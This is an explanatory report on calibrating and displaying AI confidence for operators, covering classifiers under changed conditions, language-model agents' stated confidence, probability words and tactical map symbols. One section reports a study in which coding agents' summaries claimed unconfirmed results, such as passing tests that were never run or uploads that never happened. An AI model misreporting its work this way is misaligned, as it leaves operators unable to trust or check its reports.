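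*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found in a preregistered experiment that conformal sets helped people make better decisions. Participants did a difficult task with no help, with a fixed number of top-ranked labels, or with conformal sets whose size varied from case to case. Both kinds of set contained the true answer equally often, so comparing them isolated the value of showing uncertainty through set size.

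### When conditions differ from the calibration data

In 2021, according to Air Force Times, a US Air Force general described an experimental target-recognition program that was "confidently wrong". The original Defense One report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, explains that the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view, then several missiles in data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down. On the second task, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. If every score was close to 90%, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.65.

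The general, Daniel Simpson, blamed the training data. His account omits the number of images and how the program computed its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the angle.

Later radar experiments measured the effect of viewing angle separately. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks to recognize 40 types of civilian vehicle from certain angles and tested them at others. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

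Such drops can happen when a network relies on something other than the target. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in images from an older military collection, and a network trained on what was left still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the newer collection, a network that was 97% accurate in familiar scenes was only 23% accurate in new ones. A network given only the vehicle was 31% accurate in the new scenes, so the surroundings were reducing the first network's accuracy there.

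Another experiment left 10 of the 40 vehicle types out of the training images at the test angle. With a 45-degree gap, the network identified these types correctly 9% of the time and mislabeled 90% of their images as vehicles it had seen at that angle. Shaya measured accuracy, not confidence scores, but the result shows how missing training data can lead a classifier to give a specific wrong name.

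#### Why the repairs stop working

Temperature scaling fails because T is fixed in advance. If the network produces equally large logits for unfamiliar images but is right less often, the old T leaves the scores too high. Choosing a better T requires labeled cases from the new conditions. Even a new T may not be enough, because the top softmax score can't fall below 1 divided by the number of classes. With three classes, the top score is always at least 33%, so no temperature could lower the scores to match an accuracy of 25%.

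Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration in 2019 on images with 80 combinations of distortion type and severity. Temperature scaling gave low calibration error on mild distortions but much higher error on severe ones, where ensembles did better. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested calibrated classifiers of handwritten and printed digits and reported an expected calibration error of 1.5% on the original collections and 16.2% on a new one.

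Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. Expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04 on average for clear images but between 0.32 and 0.82 under the heaviest cloud, nearly always because of overconfidence. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling did not reduce ECE under moderate cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after). The clouds were artificial, but *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) also found that existing methods for labeling satellite images were overconfident in cloudy regions.

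The scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On clear images, discarding the 10% of cases with the lowest scores raised accuracy on the rest. Under heavy cloud, this gain almost disappeared, and for a few networks under severe sensor noise, discarding those cases lowered accuracy. An operator could learn to discount a score that always runs 20 points too high, but discounting doesn't help when right and wrong answers receive similar scores.

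Newer models are not always overconfident when conditions change, but recalibration can make them overconfident. When Hekler and colleagues tested three recent models on a new collection of ImageNet-style photographs, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 because the models had started out underconfident and their accuracy dropped towards their confidence scores. Temperature scaling removes this initial underconfidence. Under the most severe image corruption, one model, EVA, had an expected calibration error (ECE) 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

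Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Networks trained on the same images can all learn to rely on the same background, and will then agree in a new scene. In the cloud tests, ensembles reduced calibration error under moderate cloud, but most of it remained. Under the heaviest cloud, they increased the error for one network. Those ensembles varied only the final layer, so they are a weaker test of the method than ensembles of fully separate networks would be.

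Conformal sets keep their guarantee only when new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, a condition that *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets out for robot monitoring. If the set includes every label scoring at least 8%, an overhead image scored 98% for the wrong class produces a set that looks precise to the operator but contains only the wrong label.

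Calibration can fail even if the images look the same as they did in testing. Suppose that in testing, of every 100 detections the classifier scored at 80%, 80 were real targets and 20 were decoys. If decoys are ten times as common on the mission, the classifier will give that score to 200 decoys for every 80 targets, and only 29% of those detections will be right.

One promising approach measures how unfamiliar each case is. For the detectors in automated cars, *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) compares the network's internal description of each object with those of correctly detected objects from training, and adjusts the temperature for each object. This beat standard recalibration in both familiar and changed conditions, with cameras and with lidar. Roschewitz and colleagues found a simpler way to help single networks, by including a small number of unrelated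 images when calibrating. However, both their study and the cloud tests found that methods that improve calibration under changed conditions often worsen it under familiar ones.

### What to measure before showing a score

A tester should first identify the conditions in which operators will use the classifier. For target recognition, these include the sensor, viewing angle, weather, background, and expected mix of targets, decoys and unknown objects. The tester should report results separately for each important condition, because a classifier can be overconfident in some conditions even if its confidence matches its accuracy on average. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection, notes that miscalibration in new settings can vary with the object's class, size and location.

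For each condition, the tester needs the accuracy, the average score, a reliability diagram, and either the Brier score or the ECE, stating how scores were grouped for the ECE. The tester also needs a separate measure of discrimination, such as the accuracy that remains after setting aside the lowest-scoring 10% of cases. The tester should report the share of wrong answers among the highest scores separately, because operators are least likely to check these errors. For a detector, the tester also needs a count of missed objects, because an object without a box has no score to calibrate.

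Estimating these figures accurately requires many cases. If a classifier is right on 90% of the cases in a score group, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 independent cases and 9 points with 10. Radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, as Shaya points out, so 100 of them provide much less information than 100 independent cases. Such images also must not be split between the training and test sets.

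There is less evidence about calibration for some sensors, such as sonar. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a review, describes methods that estimate uncertainty, including one for detecting fish. Before an interface can show such an estimate as a percentage, someone has to compare it with how often the detector is right.

The tests should cover the display as well as the raw score. If the interface turns scores into labels such as "somewhat confident" and "highly confident", the tester should check how often the classifier is right at each label. Trials with users should also include changed conditions. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) has a design worth copying, in which 600 participants each used one of four displays to label images that were easy or hard, and familiar or altered.

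Finally, the tester has to establish which conditions the evidence doesn't cover and how the system will detect them. Shaya proposes a rule for radar that needs only the recorded viewing angle. If that angle differs too much from the angle of the nearest reference image of a candidate vehicle, the system should refer the case to an analyst. The interface could then show "not tested at this angle" instead of a percentage.

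## Confidence stated by language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model writes a command, software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. When an operator asks the agent how sure it is, it can write "I am 90% sure", and an interface can show that figure beside the answer.

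When a language-model agent states a confidence figure, the model generates it as text, as a likely continuation of what came before. Nothing in that process forces the number to match how often such answers are right, although it looks like the figures that planners derive from simulated runs and classifiers from classification scores. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

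The stated number isn't entirely arbitrary, though. The same paper describes research showing that models compute a confidence while generating the answer and retrieve it when asked. But it also cites a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that the internal signal behind the stated number is unrelated to the one that tracks correctness. A model can therefore contain useful information about its own accuracy that isn't reflected in the confidence it reports to the operator.

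### Four ways to get a figure

When an agent tells an operator that a bridge can carry a 40-tonne vehicle, the easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the agent for one. Any model can provide this figure, known as verbal confidence.

Software can instead read the token probabilities. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, the figure is 70%. This works well for one-word answers. A long answer could be worded in many ways, each with a low probability, so the figure partly measures doubt about wording. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two methods. It has the model begin a stated confidence with "0." and reads the probability P(d) of each digit d that could come next:

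c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the digit 9 has a probability of 60%, 8 has 30% and 5 has 10%, the confidence c is 0.88.

Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times and count the answers. Seven "yes" answers give a confidence of 70% in "yes". This takes ten times as much computation, and a model that has learned a wrong fact may repeat it every time. It is also impractical when the agent's actions can't be undone and repeated.

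Finally, a verifier can check the finished answer. The verifier may be a different model or the same one with a new prompt, such as one asking whether the answer is "True" or "False". The probability the verifier assigns to "True" then serves as the confidence figure.

### How the figures compare

Neither verbal confidence nor token probabilities consistently performs better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons of the two reached different conclusions, and shows that the better method can change with how they are compared, even for the same answers.

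*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three ways of measuring GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement across samples correlated most with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for verbal confidence and 0.19 for the True/False check), but verbal confidence worked best for choosing which answers to set aside. With only 50 questions, all these differences could be due to chance. On competition mathematics, where the model got almost everything wrong, it stated a usable confidence figure in only 3 of 50 cases, and those three figures averaged 92%.

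A True/False check can be better calibrated than token probabilities and still be poorly calibrated. For one model with 8 billion parameters, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.32 to 0.34 with the check, compared with 0.38 with average token probability.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can make calibration worse, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent. Training aimed at calibration can improve it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, such training reduced the calibration error of a method based on repeated samples from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of questions, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

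A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, revised its test of factual knowledge in October 2026. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

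These rates greatly affect how often an operator gets a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. If it guessed on 11% of the rest, it gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, so about 93% of the answers it gave were right. A model that knew as much but guessed on 50% of the rest would give 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, and only 73% of its answers would be right.

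### Confidence in longer tasks

An agent may take dozens of steps, but an operator mostly wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well three models could predict this on 100 programming tasks. Each model wrote a solution, called a patch, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. Newer models have since replaced all three.

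The last three columns of the table show discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random estimates would score 50%.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate on reviewing the patch | Discrimination before the task | Discrimination on review | Discrimination after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% | 55% |
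| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% | 64% |

Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell good work from bad, although the differences between columns are within the margin of error. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success before the task because a key setting would be hard to identify. After reviewing a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

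Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, at roughly twice the cost. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, and ordinary recalibration would have corrected them better. For the other two models, estimates fell further for bad patches, which suggests that the reviewers found real faults. Agreement between models was a poor substitute for checking. Before the tasks, all three predicted the same outcome in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

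Confidence can also drift during a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents estimated at every step how likely they were to succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of 300 research questions correctly but was overconfident at every step, by 25 percentage points early on and by 61 points at the few late steps. In simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, was 12 points underconfident over the first ten steps and 42 points overconfident over the last ten. An average over the whole run hides this drift because the underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel out.

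In the household tasks, a formula that used only the number of steps taken distinguished successful runs from failed ones better than Qwen's stated confidence did, scoring 76% against 53%, because failing runs tended to be longer. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 29%, which means that its higher estimates tended to go with failure. Recalibration almost eliminated its calibration error, but only by making nearly all its estimates the same, at about 11%. On the research questions, where runs were short, Gemini's stated confidence was a better guide than the step count.

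Operators can't reliably infer an agent's chance of completing a task from its confidence in each step. In the household tasks, Qwen was underconfident about individual steps but overconfident about the whole task. Even multiplying the steps' actual success rates underestimated the chance of getting through the first 20 steps without a mistake, giving 49% when the true figure was 62%. Multiplication assumes that mistakes are independent, but they clustered in the same runs.

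In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to rate their confidence after finishing each task. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where it got worse for some of the newest models.

### What an agent's report leaves out

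An operator who has delegated a task often sees only the agent's closing summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with logs of what coding agents did, using 5,851 sessions with real developers. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. Another language model, given only the summary, could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

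Reports have to leave some actions out, since the median session had 59 and operators don't want to read a summary of each. But the reports gave almost as little detail when the session went well as when a developer later had to correct the code, so an operator can't treat a lack of detail as a warning. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan instead of the log.

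Some reports also described results that the log did not support. One stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files without running them. Another stated that the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. These examples come from coding agents, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code, so other kinds of agents may behave differently.

An operator who sees only the agent's summary can't tell whether any action confirmed the result it describes. Adding "95% confident" doesn't help much, because the same model writes both the claim and the figure. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the plan and the log alongside the summary, and marking any claimed result that has no confirming action. For "all tests pass", the interface would search the log for a test run and mark the claim if it found none, so the operator would know what to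 check.

### Confidence for a whole answer or its parts

A long answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses, so a single confidence figure may not show which parts are weak. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer that a language model had written in advance, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

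| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | no significant change | no significant change | 62% |
| Reasoning steps | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Single words | 73% | no significant change | no significant change | 65% |

Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made people check less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the display as a check in itself. Word-level highlighting made people agree with the AI more but did not make them more accurate. This looks like a change in bias (how readily people agree) with no gain in sensitivity (how well they tell right answers from wrong ones).

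Showing a confidence figure for the whole answer did not significantly change people's agreement with the AI or how much they checked overall, but it lowered their confidence in their own answers. People who saw this figure also reported searching the web more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. One participant wrote that "at around 50%, I had to really dig".

The groups differed in more than the amount of detail. The word-level figures came from token probabilities and the others from verbal confidence, and each type had its own visual design. The researchers also chose not to correct the figures for overconfidence, and better-calibrated figures might have led to different behavior.

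The same design choice arises in tools that summarize many documents for intelligence analysts. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025) proposes and evaluates eight visual conventions for marking uncertain parts of a summary. It also describes a system in which three virtual agents help the analyst check the text. Its four prototypes are an interactive simulation and three narrated videos, so this is exploratory design work. *Yes, No, Maybe So*, from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a plan to interview analysts as they look at model outputs with uncertainty information. It notes that it is unclear how analysts use this information.

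### Battle plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force's trials of AI planning tools show why operators need confidence information about whole plans. The second trial, DASH-2, tested tools for matching aircraft and weapons to targets in the summer of 2025. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, six industry teams and one Air Force team built the tools, and crews using them competed against crews without them.

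Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the trials, described the errors as subtle, giving the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week development period, which left too little time to build in checks.

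At this speed, most of the work moves from writing plans to checking them. If a crew needed 90 seconds to check each plan, checking ten would take 15 minutes and use up nearly all the time saved. With a confidence figure that separated sound plans from faulty ones, the crew would know which plans to check first. Another remedy, which Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programs, proposed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, is to limit the tools to narrow uses, where operators still have a good sense of what the results should look like.

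Public reporting on DASH-2 doesn't mention any confidence display, how many plans failed, or whether the tools used language models. Asking the tools for a confidence percentage might not have exposed the cloud error, because a tool that leaves the weather out of its plan may also leave it out of its confidence estimate.

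## Numbers and words for probability

Software that estimates a 90% chance of being right can show this as "90%", "9 in 10", "80% to 95%" or "very likely". People don't read these formats in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from intelligence analysis, climate science and medicine, where people write the estimates, so only some of it applies to software's confidence displays.

### Percentages, frequencies and ranges

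A percentage is compact and easy to compare across cases, but it can look more exact than the evidence behind it. If testers had only a few cases at each score, a change from 87% to 88% shows a difference nobody has measured. Rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% removes most of this false precision.

A frequency such as "right in 9 of 10 cases like this" equals 90% but makes clear that the figure describes a group of cases. The denominator should stay fixed, because comparing 7 in 8 with 17 in 20 takes arithmetic. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a Canadian intelligence unit that added scores from 0/10 to 10/10 to the probability words in its reports between 2004 and 2011. Staff resisted the numbers at first, especially percentages, because readers might think that someone had calculated the figures scientifically. They got used to the numbers, and Barnes,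 who ran the trial, reported that people paid more attention to the analysts' estimates as a result.

A range shows that the estimate is rough, but gives the operator less to act on. If an agent labels ten recommendations "60% to 90%", the operator should expect between one and four of them to be wrong. The interface also has to make clear whether the range is a category that the score fell into or a margin of error around a best estimate. Dhami and Mandel's research review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, reports that people prefer single figures to ranges for food safety risks, and that some policymakers have asked for single figures too.

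### Why people use words

Most people would rather give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, which Dhami and Mandel describe as a "preference paradox." Words come more easily to the writer and avoid false precision. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the second reason for using them, because most judgments don't rest on quantitative data and numbers could make them look overly precise.

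In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call, where a seven-point probability scale rarely fits. Of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited, only a tiny percentage used the official scale.

A less creditable reason for using words instead of numbers is that a vague word is hard to prove wrong. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that numbers can increase accountability and expose errors. In experiments by Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), reported in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, people chose their language strategically when they had an incentive to persuade.

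These reasons don't all apply equally to software. An agent that has already computed a score saves no effort by turning it into a word. False precision and the operator's time are still concerns. A familiar word might be quicker to take in than a number, but the main experiments on probability words let people read at their own pace, so they don't show whether it is.

### How differently people read the same word

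The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned a probability to each of 19 phrases, and he published the data in *CAPphrase*. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the spread of answers for each phrase.

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90% to 99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60% to 85% |
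| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5% to 30% |

If a display showed "likely", one operator might expect four errors in ten recommendations and another only one or two. The participants chose to take part, and most were well-educated native English speakers in Britain or North America, so a more varied group might disagree more.

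A probability word can be vague even for one person. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which "possible" spanned 63 percentage points for some physicians. Its meaning also shifts with context, such as whether it describes a success or a failure.

Words can also steer a decision. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working than when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that the opposite is true of numbers. An interface could describe a 60% score as "somewhat confident" or "far from certain". The choice might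 change how readily operators accept the advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

### Official scales

Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, tried to fix the meanings of such words. His essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a briefer who says that an airfield is "almost certainly" military because the evidence makes this about 90% likely. None of the three current scales below allows "almost certainly" for 90%.

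The US scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive also permits a second set of words, such as "probable" for "likely". The British scale, called the Probability Yardstick, has approximate limits. The third scale is in NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures.

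| United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to below 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
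| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to below 100% | Highly likely: above 90% |

"Highly likely" means 80% to 90% in a British report but more than 90% in a NATO one. An estimate of 42% is "unlikely" on the US scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and an "even chance" on NATO's. The British scale also has gaps between bands, including one at exactly 50%. An analyst can round to the nearest band, but software that produces a score in a gap, such as 92%, needs a rule for choosing the word.

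Readers can also assume a different meaning from the official one. In Kucharski's quiz, the median answer for "realistic possibility" was 60%, well above the official British range. An earlier scale from Britain's Defence Intelligence, which Ho and colleagues reproduce, put the phrase at 25% to 50%.

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. All three organizations rate confidence separately from probability, as high, moderate or low, according to how sound the basis for a judgment is. NATO requires good information from several kinds of source for high confidence. The US directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An operator with intelligence training might therefore read "highly confident" on a decision aid as a statement about the quality of the evidence, when the designer meant a 90% chance of being right. The two can differ. For example, an agent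 might give a 60% score that testers have checked on thousands of cases, or a 90% score in fog, where nobody has tested it.

Ho and colleagues based a scale on what readers already think the words mean. They asked Americans for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability meant by each of four phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). One of their methods used these answers to calculate how well each probability fits each phrase, then set the boundary where two neighboring phrases fit equally well. Under this method, "very likely" covered 75% to 100%, while the IPCC defines it as above 90%. They then looked at how Australian and British readers interpreted sentences from IPCC reports. Only about a quarter of the readers' best estimates fell within the IPCC's bands, even though they could consult its table. At least 40% fell within the new bands, although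 some of that gain may come from wider bands at the extremes.

### Printing the number beside the word

Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers interpret probability words more accurately when the number is in the same sentence. According to Wintle and colleagues, readers who had only a link to the IPCC's table opened it about one time in eight, and 27% of their estimates fell within the official bands. Printing the band in brackets after the word raised the share to 40%. Readers also did better with the brackets in later studies, including one with samples from 24 countries.

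Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with the US scale, whose bands are easier to follow because, unlike the IPCC's, they don't overlap. They showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official band.

| Format | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates within the band |
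|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Word with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Word with the band shown on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Word with the band in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people who had the link or the mouse-over feature used it. A confidence display that puts its definitions in a help page or a pop-up would probably have the same problem.

Unlike these experiments, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested numbers alone, using the NATO scale with 1,202 people. Participants read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, with the probability given as a word such as "likely", a range such as "60% to 90%", or both. The range alone and the combination each produced more agreement than the word alone on all three measures, but the combination was no better than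 the range alone.

Adding a word to a number can make people's estimates of a risk less accurate. Mandel and Irwin cite a study by Knapp and colleagues on how people understand the risks of a cancer treatment. Participants overestimated the risk when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it far more when the word "common" was added.

This evidence supports displaying confidence as a number, with or without a probability word. But the experiments measured whether readers understood the intended probability, and understanding it does not guarantee a better decision.

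### A confidence bar beside a classifier's suggestions

In *Communicating Uncertain Information from Deep Learning Models in Human Machine Teams*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2020) measured how well 286 people recruited online could identify the subjects of 24 photographs. Participants typed their answers, either working alone or after seeing one or five suggestions from an image classifier. Some of those who saw suggestions also saw a bar showing the classifier's confidence in each one, from 0 to 100%. The researchers chose some photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly and some that it had labeled incorrectly.

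| What participants saw | Answers matching the exact label | Participants' confidence in their answers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 25% | 63% |
| Five suggestions in alphabetical order | 47% | 67% |
| One suggestion | 46% | 71% |
| One suggestion with a bar | 49% | 66% |
| Five ranked suggestions | 49% | 73% |
| Five ranked suggestions with bars | 50% | 73% |

Suggestions greatly improved accuracy, but the bars made no significant difference, even when the researchers also accepted synonyms or broader categories as correct. This may be because people could learn more by checking a suggestion against the photograph than by looking at the bar. An operator who can't inspect the evidence as easily might benefit more from the bar.

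The study had fewer than 50 people in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit. It also did not separate cases where the classifier was right from cases where it was wrong. A bar that helped people reject bad suggestions but made them doubt good ones could leave average accuracy unchanged. The paper does not report whether the classifier's confidence was calibrated.

### What coarse categories discard

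Replacing a confidence score with one of two labels, such as "somewhat confident" and "highly confident", rounds the score. How much useful information the operator loses depends on where the designer puts the cut-off and how many recommendations the operator can check.

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 20 each at calibrated confidence scores of 95%, 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. These groups contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 errors. The table shows how many of the 25 errors an operator would find on average by checking the lowest-confidence recommendations first and choosing at random among those shown with the same confidence.

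| Display | Errors found in 20 checks | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 5 | 10 |
| Two labels, cut-off at 80% | 7 | 14 |
| Two labels, cut-off at 70% | 8 | 16 |
| Two labels, cut-off at 60% | 9 | 13 |
| Percentage | 9 | 16 |

For a given workload, two labels work as well as the percentage if the cut-off between them is right. The percentage works for both 20 and 40 checks, but the best cut-off for the labels differs between the two, and the designer may not know how busy the operator will be.

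A probability scale with more categories preserves more information, up to a point. Dhami and Mandel report that coarser scales make forecasts less accurate. Wintle and colleagues warn that people may struggle to recall or distinguish more than seven verbal categories, although forecasters can use nine to twelve numerical ones. People also round numbers themselves, and Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the quiz answers were multiples of 10. Steps of 10 percentage points may therefore be fine enough for most displays.

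A few verbal labels make the most sense when the operator has seconds to decide and only two or three possible responses, such as accepting a plan or checking it, because each label can correspond to a response. Numbers are better suited to comparing several options, combining the agent's estimate with other evidence, or justifying the decision afterwards. Even when accountability matters, the interface can show a word during the mission and log the exact score, so investigators can check later whether the agent was calibrated.

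Operators who see only words need to learn what the words stand for. In the example, "highly confident" recommendations are right 90% of the time if the cut-off is 80%, but only 80% of the time if it is 60%, and operators cannot tell from the label which cut-off the designer chose. Training should cover both the cut-off and how often the agent is right at each label, because an operator who knows only that "highly confident" means "above 80%" could take 80% as the typical figure. If the designer later moves the cut-off, the labels will stay the same, so operators will need to learn the new figures.

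## Graphical uncertainty on tactical maps and tracks

A tactical map shows each ship, aircraft, vehicle or unit as a symbol. Operators call the symbol a track if the system keeps updating it as reports arrive. A screen with dozens of tracks has little room for a percentage or phrase beside each one, so designers often show uncertainty by fading or blurring the symbol, or by drawing a shape around it.

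### What can be uncertain about a symbol

A report about an object can be uncertain in several ways at once. MITRE (2004), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, gave a sample message in Cursor on Target, a format military systems use to exchange reports. The message gives the object's latitude and longitude, with a horizontal error of 3 metres. It also gives the object's type, a code for how the sender obtained the position, the time of the report, and a time 24 hours later when the report goes stale. Software that receives the message can therefore show uncertainty about position, source and age. But the sample gives no probability for the object's type, so a map that relied on it could not show how uncertain the identification was.

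Military symbols have traditionally shown little uncertainty. *Visualization of Uncertainty*, a US Air Force briefing (Aleva and Schaffner, 2005), examined the standard American symbol set of the time. Its symbols could carry up to ten kinds of information about an object, but only two features showed uncertainty. A yellow, irregular outline meant the object was unknown, and a dotted outline meant it was planned or expected rather than present. NATO's APP-6E standard has since added an area of uncertainty. Luciad's developer guide, *Area of uncertainty*, describes this as a circle or ellipse based on the last reported position and the sensor's accuracy.

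| What is uncertain | Example | Suitable visual means | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A sensor gives a ship's direction but not its distance | Ring or ellipse | Operators treat the edge as a limit |
| Identity | An aircraft is 70% likely to be hostile | Blurred, faded or blended icon, or a label | Operators overlook a faint symbol that matters |
| Age | The last report is 40 minutes old | Fading in steps, or a time label | Operators mistake an old report for a doubtful identity |
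| Source | Two sensors disagree | A mark for the conflict, with details on hover | Operators never open the details |
| Future path | A ship may turn or slow down | Cone, cloud or set of sample paths | Operators forget that the ship could leave the cone |

A designer can show uncertainty by changing the symbol itself, which takes no extra space but can make the symbol harder to see, or by adding a shape, which leaves the symbol clear but covers more of the map. Military symbols already use color to separate friendly, hostile and neutral objects, so if green and red also showed high and low confidence, a friendly unit whose position is uncertain could look hostile. Lightness, blur and opacity are safer if each shows only one kind of uncertainty.

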